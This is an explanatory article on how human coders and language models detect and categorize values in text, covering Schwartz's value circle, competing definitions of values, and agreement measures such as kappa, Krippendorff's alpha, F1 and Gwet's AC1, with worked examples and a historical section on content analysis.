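# Agreement among human coders and language models in detecting and categorizing values in text

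## The coding task and its categories

Value coding is the practice of reading a text and recording which human values it expresses, such as fairness, safety or respect for tradition. Social scientists use it to study political speech, news and social media. Computer scientists train software to code large collections of text, and some AI developers use value coding to analyze public input on how their systems should behave. The coder, who assigns the labels, may be a person or a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT. Because the labels rest on judgement, the worth of a value-coding study depends heavily on whether a second coder would have assigned the same ones.

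The statement "The AI should be fun" comes from Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic project in which members of the public submitted and voted on rules for a chatbot. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) quotes it to show how hard such comments are to interpret. A coder can make three decisions about it. Detection is deciding whether the statement expresses a value at all, since its author may care about enjoyment or may only want a livelier product. Categorization is deciding which value it expresses. On the list that many researchers use, fun could fall under hedonism (pleasure) or stimulation (excitement and novelty). Type sorting is deciding what sort of statement it is, which here could be a value, a goal for the chatbot's designers or an instruction about its tone.

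Coders can agree on one of these decisions and disagree on another. Two coders may both find a value in the sentence, but one may label it hedonism and the other stimulation. They may also both choose hedonism but disagree about whether the author has stated a value or a design goal that serves one. Another comment from the same project reads "The AI should not give advice". Both coders may call it a policy, while only one thinks it reveals a value.

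Most published agreement figures concern detection and categorization. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition to build software that decides whether an argument draws on a given value. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,079 people how strongly social media posts express each of 19 values. Neither study tested type sorting, which is deciding whether a text is a value, a policy or a slogan.

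### Values, goals, norms, policies and slogans

Klingefjord and colleagues list six comments from the Anthropic project and ask whether all of them are values. Some look to them like policies, some like goals, some like vague aspirations. Grammar is little help in telling these apart, because all six comments begin with "The AI should". Nor is the topic. Here are five statements of different types, all about truthfulness:

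- A value is a standard of what is worth wanting or honouring, which a person applies when choosing. "It matters to be truthful with people, even when the truth is unwelcome."
- A goal is a state of affairs that someone wants to bring about. "Halve the number of factual errors the assistant makes."
- A norm is a shared expectation about what people ought to do. "Someone who gives advice ought to admit what they don't know."
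- A policy is an instruction that fixes what an agent does in a class of cases. "The AI should remain unbiased and state only proven facts."
- A slogan is a ready-made phrase that signals a side in a public dispute. "Facts, not feelings."

Values and norms are hard to separate, partly because norms often grow out of values. The encyclopedia article *Values* (2015) describes societies and groups as having value-based norms, which tell people what they must do to act rightly. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* distinguishes the two by how abstract they are. Norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations, whereas a value applies across them, and a person ranks it against their other values. The sentence about giving advice is a norm by that test, while truthfulness is a value because it also applies to situations such as selling a car or writing a reference.

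Slogans cause a different difficulty. A value may have led a person to a slogan, but it isn't always clear from the slogan which value it was. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks flat organizations are right and hierarchies wrong. That person may want disempowered people to be heard, or may simply believe that large hierarchies are inefficient. They may also hold the position because of peer pressure, with no relevant value behind it. A coder who has only the slogan must guess, so two careful coders can reach different answers.

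### Schwartz's circle

Coders usually categorize values using Schwartz's list. He derived ten basic values from three requirements he considered universal to human life: meeting individuals' biological needs, coordinating with other people, and maintaining the survival and welfare of groups. He arranged the values in a circle so that the closer two values are, the more similar their motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

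The arrangement is based on the consequences of acting on each value. Defying authority expresses both self-direction and stimulation, so those two are neighbours. It also conflicts with conformity, which is across the circle from them. Seeking personal success tends to strengthen a person's social position and authority, so achievement is next to power. It can also get in the way of helping others, so achievement is far from benevolence.

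Adjacent values can be very similar. Schwartz explains that tradition and conformity both involve subordinating oneself to socially imposed expectations. They differ mainly in the source of those expectations, which is parents, teachers and bosses for conformity, and religious and cultural custom for tradition. Benevolence and conformity both lead people to cooperate, benevolence out of an internalized concern and conformity to avoid trouble. These distinctions are hard to code because the categories differ by motive, and a text often reports what someone did or wants done without giving the motive. For example, "I always help my neighbours when they ask" fits benevolence and conformity about equally well unless the writer says why.

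In 1992 Schwartz wrote that his division of the circle of values into ten was "arbitrary" and that a better one might replace it. He and his colleagues later compared the values to the continuous circle of colours. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19 values.

| Original 10 values | Central motive | Categories in the 19-value version |
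|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| (between power and security) | Keeping up one's public image | Face |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
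| Tradition | Keeping cultural and religious customs | Tradition |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| (between conformity and benevolence) | Recognizing one's own insignificance | Humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Most of the new categories were made by splitting an old one into two or three. Face and humility are harder to place. Face overlaps with power, since both involve a concern for status, and with security, since both involve avoiding humiliation. The older questionnaires measured humility as part of tradition, although the definition of tradition did not mention it. Humility is a borderline case because a humble person may be thinking of others or merely complying with what society expects. The 20-category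 version, which Kiesel and colleagues use, keeps these 19 and adds "universalism: objectivity". Its 20 categories cover 54 narrower values.

A researcher can merge neighbouring values to reduce the 19 to roughly the original ten, which removes some disagreements. If one coder marks "power: dominance" and another marks "power: resources", they disagree at the fine level but agree at the coarse one. If one marks hedonism and the other stimulation, they still disagree after the merger, because these were separate values in the original ten.

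The evidence for the 19 values comes from questionnaires. Schwartz and colleagues had 6,059 people in ten countries read short descriptions of what a person wants and rate how much that person resembled them. The answers supported distinguishing the 19 values. This is good evidence about how people's own priorities are structured, but much weaker evidence that a reader can tell the 19 apart in somebody else's sentence. In older questionnaires, items that specialists had written for one of ten values also captured the motives of neighbouring values, because the boundaries between them are fuzzy. Members of the public don't write their comments with the circle of values in mind, so the values in those comments are unlikely to be easier to tell apart.

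### Two definitions of a value

Schwartz defines values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance", which serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or a group. On this definition, a broad goal is a value if it guides someone's life across many situations.

The philosopher Charles Taylor starts from choice instead. In his view, people use their values as a language for comparing options, in which one course of action looks noble and another drab. He calls this strong evaluation, and Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, treats it as Taylor's central concept. When interviewing people about AI, Klingefjord and colleagues define values, following Taylor, as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In their example, someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend wants a place that is open and that allows intimacy.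 Both are criteria, but only intimacy points to a value, because the person cherishes it beyond the choice of restaurant.

Suppose a member of the public writes, "The AI should help people get rich." A coder who follows Schwartz can put this under "power: resources", whose motive is control of material and social resources. A coder who follows Taylor will probably call it a goal, because people mostly want money for what it makes possible, and will want to know what this author hopes it makes possible. The coders disagree about whether the statement expresses a value, even though each has applied their definition correctly. More training would not resolve the disagreement unless it settled which definition to use.

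The two approaches also differ in breadth. Schwartz's values hold across situations, whereas Klingefjord and colleagues regard values as highly contextual. They narrow Taylor's definition further, so that a value is a set of things a person attends to in some shared kind of choice, where the person considers attending to them part of living well. Under this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person who cares about honesty watches for doubts about the strength of their own evidence, another looks for phrasings the listener will not misread, and a third attends to whether their words match their inner sense of what is true. In Schwartz's older questionnaire, honesty is a single item under benevolence. A coder using his list could therefore give all three people the same label, while a coder using the narrower definition could give each a different one.

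Separating intrinsic from instrumental values also requires a coder to know more about the person than applying Schwartz's categories does. A coder can apply Schwartz's categories from the text alone, even if the motive is often unclear. To judge whether someone wants a thing only as a means to something else, the coder needs to know that person's reasons, which a single sentence rarely reveals. Coders working from one-line comments can't ask about those reasons, but an interviewer can. Klingefjord and colleagues have a chatbot ask before it writes up a person's value on a values card, a short text listing what the person attends to. They also concede that the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental is "a bit vague" and leave its defence for elsewhere.

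### What coders read and how they may answer

The unit of coding is the stretch of text that a coder labels, and it can be as small as a word. Counting words from a list is quick and perfectly repeatable, but it ignores context, and even a word as central as "freedom" is ambiguous. When Schwartz and colleagues divided self-direction into thought and action, the old questionnaire item on freedom fitted both. Other researchers label single sentences. Kiesel and colleagues describe ValueNet, a collection of 21,000 one-sentence descriptions of mostly ordinary situations, such as deciding whether to say "I miss mom".

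Kiesel and colleagues chose the argument as the unit for their competition. Each argument has a conclusion, a premise, and a mark showing whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. The labels apply to the premise because it contains the ethical reasoning. Epstein and colleagues use the social media post, and when a post replies to or quotes another, they show the coder both. An interview is longer still, and can contain the speaker's own account of why something matters, along with changes of mind that a coder has to reconcile. Longer units give coders more evidence but also more opportunities to disagree, so agreement on posts may not predict agreement on interviews.

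Sometimes the text names the value explicitly. One argument in the competition defends economic sanctions by saying that they provide security and ensure fair treatment, and it is labeled "security: societal" and "universalism: concern". More often the reader has to infer the value. Kiesel and colleagues discuss an argument that social media is good for us because it fosters free speech, though it may make people less polite. The argument does not state that free speech is desirable in general, but it works only for a reader who believes this and ranks free speech above politeness. This implied value is part of the argument, but a coder has to reconstruct it, and two coders may do so differently.

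The same argument can be labeled differently depending on what a label is supposed to record. The writer mentions politeness, which belongs to interpersonal conformity, in order to rank something else above it. A coder who asks which values the text brings up will mark conformity. Kiesel and colleagues ask which values the argument resorts to, which gives a coder good reason to leave conformity out. The instructions need to specify what to record before coding starts, because otherwise the coders are answering different questions.

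Some designs force a single label on each text. Kiesel and colleagues instead require a yes or no for each of the 20 categories, so an argument can have several labels or none. Between 88% and 92% of the arguments in the main collection, depending on the portion, have at least two labels, and a single forced label would have recorded only part of the answer for these. Among arguments from *The New York Times*, only 41% have at least two labels and 15% have none, which a forced choice without a "none" option would have hidden.

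Epstein and colleagues have coders rate each of 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6, which records how strongly a coder sees a value as well as whether they see it. Their example is a post saying that not all disabilities are visible. All their coders agree that it strongly expresses concern for equality and does not express tradition, but they disagree about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about what one concludes from appearances, and others see much less humility in it. If each coder could have given only one label, they might all have chosen equality, and the data would not have shown their disagreement about humility.

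The format can also change how much agreement a study reports for the same judgments. Suppose one coder thinks "The AI should be fun" expresses only hedonism, and another thinks it expresses only stimulation. If each must choose a single label, they don't agree at all. If each makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, one per category, they agree on 18, or 90%, because both said no to tradition, humility, face and fifteen other categories that hardly anyone would have considered. Chance-corrected coefficients exist largely to address this problem, by discounting the agreement that coders would reach by labelling at random.

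## How agreement is measured and what the numbers mean

Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 sentences and decide whether each one expresses hedonism. Each coder says yes to 50 sentences, but they both say yes to only 25 of the same ones, so they disagree on 50 and both say no to the remaining 925. Five common measures put their agreement at 95%, 0.47, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.94. These figures all come from the same judgments, so a reader needs to know what each measure leaves out.

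### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of texts to which both coders give the same label, here (25 + 925) / 1,000 = 95%. A coder who never marked anything would have the same 95% agreement with either of these two. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives two reasons why percent agreement isn't comparable across studies. Coders who label at random agree more often when there are fewer categories, half the time with two and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is also higher when one category is much more common than the others.

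Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that one would expect by chance:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement, 0.95. Aₑ is the agreement expected if each coder kept their own rate of saying yes but assigned the labels at random. Each says yes 5% of the time, so both would say yes to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the sentences and no to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which makes Aₑ 0.905. The top of the fraction is the coders' agreement beyond chance (0.045), and the bottom is the most they could have achieved (0.095), so kappa is about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

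Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement one would expect if the labels had no relation to the texts. For two coders and a yes-or-no label, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a form that is easy to do by hand:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the number of labels (2,000, because two coders each gave 1,000), d is the number of sentences on which the coders disagreed (50), n₀ is the number of noes (1,900), and n₁ is the number of yeses (100). Alpha is 1 − (1,999 × 50) / 190,000, which is again about 0.47.

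Kappa and alpha give different values when one coder uses a label much more often than the other, because kappa estimates chance agreement from each coder's own rate, while alpha pools the rates. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this a flaw in kappa. They argue that a systematic difference in how often coders use a category is a form of unreliability, and that kappa does not fully penalize it. Artstein and Poesio also prefer the pooled estimate when the question is whether other coders could reproduce the labels, but they note that the difference between the coefficients is usually small and shrinks as coders are added.

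Alpha's more practical advantage is that it works with any number of coders and with missing labels. It compares every pair of labels that a text received, and weights the pairs so that each text counts in proportion to its number of labels. Krippendorff gives an example in which four observers label 12 items and 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One item has only one label, which is excluded because it can't be paired. The other 40 labels give an alpha of 0.743. Surveys in which each person labels only a few posts depend on this ability to handle missing labels.

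### The F1 score between two people

Computer scientists usually score a classifier with F1, which can also measure agreement between two people if one person's labels are treated as the reference. If the first coder's labels are the reference, the second coder's precision is 25/50, because half of the sentences they marked are in the reference, and their recall is 25/50, because they found half of the sentences in the reference. F1 is 0.50. Swapping the coders swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so either coder can be the reference. *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease* uses F1 alongside kappa to compare ten pairs of experts who marked a type of brain wave in sleep recordings.

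F1 ignores the 925 sentences that neither coder marked. When a label is rare, kappa comes close to ignoring them too. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* writes kappa in terms of the four counts, with *a* for joint noes, *d* for joint yeses, *b* and *c* for the two kinds of split, and N for the total:

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(b + c)N + 2(ad − bc)]

As *a* grows, kappa approaches 2d / (2d + b + c), which is F1. If the two coders read another 9,000 sentences and neither found hedonism in any of them, percent agreement would rise to 99.5%, kappa would rise from 0.474 to 0.497, and F1 would stay at 0.50.

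A classifier's agreement with a human coder should therefore be compared with the agreement between two human coders, rather than with 1. If a hedonism classifier scores 0.50 against the first coder's labels, it has done as well as the second coder did. A score of 0.45 would be nearly as good. A score of 0.80 would need explaining, because the classifier would be predicting the first coder's labels much better than another person can, perhaps by picking up that coder's habits.

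A reference label that combines several people's votes is usually less erratic than one person's label, so a classifier can legitimately score higher against it than two individuals score against each other. The classifier's score should instead be compared with the F1 of one person against the combined vote of the others. F1 also does not correct for chance. Marking every sentence as hedonism gives an F1 of 0.10 when 5% of sentences express it and 0.67 when half do, even though kappa is 0 in both cases. This makes F1 scores for rare and common values hard to compare, and macro F1 averages them with equal weight despite their different chance levels.

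### The dispute over rare categories

Most values are absent from most texts, and statisticians have long disagreed about how kappa treats rare labels. At the same observed agreement, kappa is lower for a rare label because Aₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is higher. With 95% observed agreement, two coders who each mark half the sentences get a kappa of 0.90, and two who each mark 5% get 0.47. Critics call this a paradox because the coders differ on 5% of the sentences in both cases.

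Prevalence-adjusted kappa sets expected agreement at one half, as though yes and no were equally likely. For two categories it reduces to 2Aₒ − 1, which is 0.90 for the hedonism coders. It equals an older coefficient called S.

Gwet's AC1 has a more elaborate justification, which Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, set out before attacking it. Gwet supposes that a coder is certain about some texts and flips a fair coin for the rest. Agreement by luck can then occur only where at least one coder flipped a coin, and half of those cases will match. Nobody can observe how often coders flip coins, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels split: always if yes and no are equally common, and almost never if one of them is rare. The formula is

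AC1 = (Aₒ − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

and π is the average share of yeses. For hedonism γ is 0.095, and AC1 is 0.94.

The argument for AC1 is that kappa estimates chance agreement as if coders guessed at every text, which is implausible. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, repeats Gwet's argument that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's estimate can approach 1. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. The lowest kappa was 0.565, and AC1 for the same ratings was 0.757. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) also favour AC1, after having three evaluators judge the quality of 57 clinical trials.

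Vach and Gerke object that γ is the probability that two independent coders *disagree*. As a label gets rarer, random labelling produces more matches, so a given level of agreement should score lower, but it scores higher on AC1. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

The problem is easy to reproduce with 1,000 sentences:

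| Two coders | Percent agreement | Kappa | F1 | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each marks 500, 475 in common | 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each marks 50, 25 in common | 95% | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| One marks 50, the other marks none | 95% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Each marks 50, none in common | 90% | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

AC1 is slightly higher for a pair in which one coder never marks anything than for the two coders who found 25 of the same sentences. Two coders who never agree on where hedonism occurs still get an AC1 of 0.89. These figures are nearly useless for judging whether people can recognize hedonism.

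Artstein and Poesio defend low kappas on similar grounds. They argue that reliability means being able to distinguish categories, and that when one category dominates, coders can agree on nearly every item without distinguishing any. Reliability therefore depends on whether they agree on the rare cases. *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, a study of health websites, reports 79.6% agreement between reviewers on one quality criterion and a kappa of −0.113, and concludes that kappa is the wrong statistic there. But both figures can be correct only if the reviewers never agreed on a single instance of the rarer answer, so a kappa just below zero describes their reliability fairly well, even if it looks absurd beside the raw agreement.

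The critics' strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, in which more than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest. Because the researchers had set the lengths, they knew the right answers and could estimate how much of the agreement came from lucky guesses. They took the rest as the true reliability. They grouped the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings, varying the difficulty, the number of categories and how unevenly the right answers were distributed. Percent agreement tracked true reliability best, accounting for 84% of its variation, compared with 72% for AC1 and 31% for kappa and alpha. In the most uneven sessions, where 99% of the answers fell on one side, kappa averaged 0.04 while true reliability averaged 0.56.

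This is good evidence that kappa overestimates how much people guess, but weaker evidence about value coding. In a session of 100 ratings with a 99-to-1 split, only about one item is in the rare category, so a single error can reduce kappa to zero. The experiment's measure of true reliability also gives full credit for agreeing on the common answer, and whether such agreement deserves full credit is the point in dispute. Finally, the length of a bar can be checked by measuring it, unlike the values in a text.

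Kappa and alpha become erratic when there are few positive cases. Suppose two coders each mark five of 100 sentences. If they have two marked sentences in common, kappa is 0.37, and if they have three, it is 0.58. *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young*, which tests a scheme for coding stories of recovery from mental illness, reports a kappa of 0.00 for an item on visual difficulty, although coders repeated their own labels 98.8% of the time. Probably almost no narrator had a visual difficulty, in which case the zero mostly reflects a lack of cases to test on. The remedy is to double-code more texts that are likely to contain the value, and switching to AC1 does not add any such texts.

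The documentation of GATE, a toolkit for processing text, suggests reporting agreement on yes and agreement on no separately, alongside kappa. For the hedonism coders, these two figures are 0.50 (the same as F1) and 0.97. Publishing the four counts would be better still, because readers could then calculate any coefficient they wanted.

### Where the thresholds come from

Krippendorff's rule is that researchers should require an alpha of at least 0.80, and may draw tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. A threshold is needed because, as Hayes and Krippendorff point out, beating chance is too easy a test. An analyst has to rely on the labels, and labels barely better than random are too unreliable for that. Agreement should therefore be judged by how far it falls short of perfect. An alpha of 0.80 means that coders disagree a fifth as much as they would by chance, and 0.667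 means a third as much. If each hedonism coder marks 50 sentences, they need 41 in common to reach 0.80 and 35 to reach 0.667, but they have only 25.

Nobody has shown exactly where the cutoff for acceptable agreement should be. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". They report that Krippendorff offered the 0.667 boundary very cautiously in 1980 and later described even 0.80 as a low standard, while a 2002 textbook found that only 0.90 would satisfy everyone. Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their bands were arbitrary. The hedonism coders' 0.47 is moderate agreement on the Landis and Koch scale, but the data would be unusable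 under Krippendorff's 0.667 boundary.

A fixed threshold is also harder to meet for rare values. In the running example, coders who each mark 50 of 1,000 sentences can differ on up to 18 and still reach 0.80, while coders who each mark 500 can differ on up to 100. The stricter limit for rare values is defensible, because coders who each marked 50 sentences and differed on 100 would not have marked any of the same ones. Even so, a researcher who drops every value that fails the test will mostly drop the rare ones. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* that if journals accept only data above 0.80, they will favour findings about evenly spread categories and make the world look more even than it is.

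Applying one coefficient's threshold to another isn't justified. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 values aren't comparable and that the Landis and Koch bands don't suit AC1. Researchers still use the same threshold for both, as in *Accuracy of owner-reported diagnoses for dogs enrolled in the Dog Aging Project*, which reports both coefficients and treats any value over 0.60 as substantial agreement.

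Sampling error also makes it uncertain whether agreement meets a cutoff, so a confidence interval is more informative than a pass or fail. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger. Alpha was 0.76. They recalculated it on 10,000 random resamples of the ratings and got a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81. The chance that the true value was below 0.70 was about 1%, and the chance that it was below 0.80 was about 95%.

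The level of agreement needed also depends on what the labels are for. Labels that train a classifier don't have to meet the same standard as labels that support a conclusion directly. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which classifiers learned well from very noisy labels, as long as the noise had no pattern. Labels with high agreement could still mislead a classifier if the few disagreements followed a pattern it could learn.

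### Several labels, ordered scales and merged categories

When coders can give a text several labels, researchers have to decide what counts as a match. Scoring 20 separate yes-or-no answers inflates agreement, as with "The AI should be fun", while requiring identical sets ignores partial overlap. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to a program for coding text, Krippendorff counts the labels that only one coder gave and divides by the total number both coders gave. If one coder labels a comment hedonism and stimulation, and the other labels it hedonism only, they disagree by one third. Rosenberg and Binkowski (2004) extended kappa to cover emails that annotators could assign to more than one type. Artstein and Poesio caution that different ways of measuring the distance between sets produce different alphas from the same labels, and that it is often unclear which measure is natural.

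An overall kappa can also hide poor agreement on a single category. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* proposes a kappa that divides the total agreement beyond chance across all categories by the maximum possible, and recommends checking each category's own kappa as well. For example, combining the hedonism label above (kappa 0.47) with a common value that each coder marks in half the sentences (kappa 0.90) gives an overall kappa of 0.83. This is above Krippendorff's higher threshold, even though the kappa for hedonism is far below the lower one.

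On an ordered scale, some disagreements are larger than others, and alpha can weight them by size. On the 0-to-6 scale that Epstein and colleagues used for values in social media posts, a coder who answers 5 is closer to one who answers 6 than to one who answers 0. For the 40 labels in Krippendorff's worked example, alpha is 0.743 when the labels are treated as names, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 when they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. The gap was wider for the newspaper articles, which the observers had rated from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Hayes and Krippendorff report an alpha of 0.76 for those ratings as ranks and 0.48 as names, because most disagreements were only one step apart. The higher figure is appropriate for someone who will use the ratings as a scale, and the lower one for someone who needs to know exactly which answer a coder would give.

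Krippendorff also gives weights for categories arranged in a circle, where the distance between two categories is measured the shorter way round. These weights seem to suit Schwartz's circle of values. With ten evenly spaced values, confusing two neighbours such as hedonism and stimulation would count about a tenth as much as confusing two values on opposite sides. However, the weights assume equal steps around the circle, and a researcher would have to justify that assumption for values.

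Merging categories often raises kappa as well as percent agreement. In *Reliability and type of consumer health documents on the World Wide Web*, annotators sorted web pages into five classes but could not separate "probably" from "possibly" reliable pages, or "probably" from "possibly" unreliable ones. Merging these grades left three classes and raised kappa in all nine comparisons. For one pair of annotators, it rose from 0.30 to 0.44, but the highest kappa in any comparison was only 0.59.

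Merging can also lower agreement, which is why Krippendorff lists both gains and losses from lumping categories among the things that alpha can measure. Suppose coders sort 300 texts equally into "power: dominance", "power: resources" and achievement. If they always agree about dominance but confuse resources with achievement, so that their labels match on only half of those texts, kappa is 0.50. Merging the two kinds of power lowers kappa to 0.25, because it removes a distinction that the coders made perfectly and keeps the one they couldn't make. Merging helps only if it joins categories that coders confuse, which may not be the ones that theory groups together.

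### Reliable labels can be wrong

Krippendorff separates three things that people call reliability. Stability is whether a coder gives the same labels when coding the same texts again. Replicability is whether different coders, working independently from the same written instructions, give the same labels. Accuracy is whether labels match a trusted standard. Replicability is stronger evidence than stability, and accuracy is stronger than both. But a trusted standard rarely exists, so researchers usually measure replicability instead.

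Coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose a language model labels any sentence containing the word "fun" as hedonism, including "It was no fun, but I kept my promise." Two copies of the model, given the same instructions and run without any randomness, will label all 1,000 sentences identically. Percent agreement will be 100%, and kappa, alpha and F1 will all be 1, even though both copies mislabel the sentence about the promise. In Krippendorff's terms, the researcher has measured stability and might mistake it for replicability. Comparing two different models is a better test, though they may also share mistakes, for instance if they learned from much the same text.

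People can also share mistakes. Artstein and Poesio remark that two witnesses may have the same prejudice and both be wrong. Krippendorff lists practices that raise agreement without making the labels more reproducible, such as choosing coders who know each other well, training them without documenting the training, and letting them settle doubtful cases by discussion. These practices give coders a shared understanding that isn't in the instructions, so a new team with the same instructions would not reach the same level of agreement.

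Low agreement is more conclusive than high agreement. If a sentence either does or doesn't express hedonism, one coder is wrong whenever the two disagree, so the pair in the running example made at least 50 errors between them. Coders can disagree without either being wrong only if the sentence has no single right answer. That may be true of some sentences, but then the labels can't serve as an answer key.

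### How errors distort totals

Many researchers are less interested in single sentences than in rates, such as how often a newspaper or a group of commenters expresses a value. When a value is rare, mistakes on individual texts usually don't cancel out in the estimated rate.

Suppose 5% of sentences really express hedonism. A coder has a sensitivity of 0.8, meaning that they mark 80% of the sentences that express it, and a specificity of 0.9, meaning that they leave unmarked 90% of those that don't. Of 1,000 sentences, 50 express hedonism and the coder finds 40. The other 950 don't, and the coder wrongly marks 95. The total is 135, so the coder reports a rate of 13.5%, nearly three times the truth:

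reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The false alarms far outnumber the misses because many more sentences lack the value than express it. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake balance only if a third of all sentences express the value. The coder overcounts the value when it is rarer than that and undercounts it when it is more common.

The coder's errors also distort comparisons between groups. If 5% of one group's comments express hedonism and 10% of another's do, this coder will report 13.5% and 17%, so a doubling looks like an increase of about a quarter. The coder can also create a difference where none exists. If both groups have a true rate of 5%, but the second writes more ambiguously and the coder's specificity for it is 0.85, the reported rates will be 13.5% and about 18%.

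High agreement between coders does not rule out this error. Two copies of the same model with these error rates would both produce an estimate of 13.5%, with a kappa of 1. Two people with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would also arrive at 13.5%, but their kappa would be only 0.20. The people are more useful because their disagreements show that something is wrong, and because a majority vote among three such people would lower the estimate to about 7%, while a vote among three copies of the model would leave it at 13.5%.

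A researcher who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.135 − 0.1) / 0.7, which is 5%. But when the value is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can badly distort the corrected figure. If the researcher assumes a specificity of 0.90 and it is really 0.87, the coder will report about 16% and the corrected figure will be 9%, almost double the true rate. Estimating specificity that closely takes a large sample of reference labels, which also come from coders, for the same kind of text.

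A coder can also be unreliable on single sentences and still get the total right. If 50 of 1,000 sentences express hedonism, and a coder misses 25 of them but wrongly marks 25 others, the coder still reports the correct rate of 5%. These labels would give a good estimate of how common hedonism is, even though they would be a poor guide to what any one person values.

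## Trained coders and word lists in content analysis

Content analysis means sorting written material into fixed categories and counting what falls into each. Social scientists used it to study values decades before machine learning, usually to get totals, such as how often a politician appealed to freedom. Much of the agreement they reported was also on totals, which is weaker evidence than it looks because two coders can reach the same total by counting different passages.

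### Value-analysis and its correlations

In the 1940s the psychologist Ralph K. White developed a method he called value-analysis. He defined a value as a goal or standard of judgment that people in a given culture treat "as if it were self-evidently desirable", and he counted how often each value occurred in a text. According to General Research Corporation's *The Echo Method and the Study of Values* (1968), a review of ways to study values, White counted only ends, meaning things a writer does not defend. For example, honesty is a value if a writer praises a shopkeeper for being honest without giving a reason, but it looks more like a means to commercial success if the writer adds that honest shops keep their customers.

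White's rule is a form of the instrumental test that a coder can apply from the text alone. It can err in both directions, because people argue at length for things they care about when they expect resistance, and they often don't justify a means whose purpose is obvious.

The review gives reliabilities for White's method ranging from the 0.60s to 0.93, the latter a correlation for the ranking of 50 values in a ten-page autobiography. Eckhardt, who worked with White, recoded the same material after six months, and his two sets of counts for 32 values correlated at 0.80. His average reliability with ten other analysts was 0.84.

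Correlated counts don't show that coders agree about individual sentences. If one coder finds 30 appeals to safety, 20 to family and 10 to fun, and another finds 60, 40 and 20, the correlation is 1. It is also 1 if both coders find 30, 20 and 10 but in entirely different sentences. Eckhardt's results suggest that high correlations can arise easily. His value counts for Winston Churchill's speeches from four periods between 1933 and 1944 correlated across periods at about 0.80, roughly the same as when one analyst coded the same material twice.

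Churchill's values may have been stable, but some values are common in almost any political speech and others are rare, which alone raises the correlation. White even found a positive correlation between the values Kennedy and Khrushchev stated in their speeches. A reliability of 0.84 is decent evidence that two analysts would rank a speaker's values similarly, but poor evidence that they would label a given sentence the same way.

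The psychologist Milton Rokeach argued in 1973 that two values, freedom and equality, were enough to tell the major political ideologies apart. In his model, socialists favour both, fascists reject both, capitalists favour only freedom, and communists favour only equality. He supported the model by counting references to values in the writings of Lenin, Hitler, the American senator Barry Goldwater and several socialists. This was an easy test because these writers are such clear examples of their ideologies.

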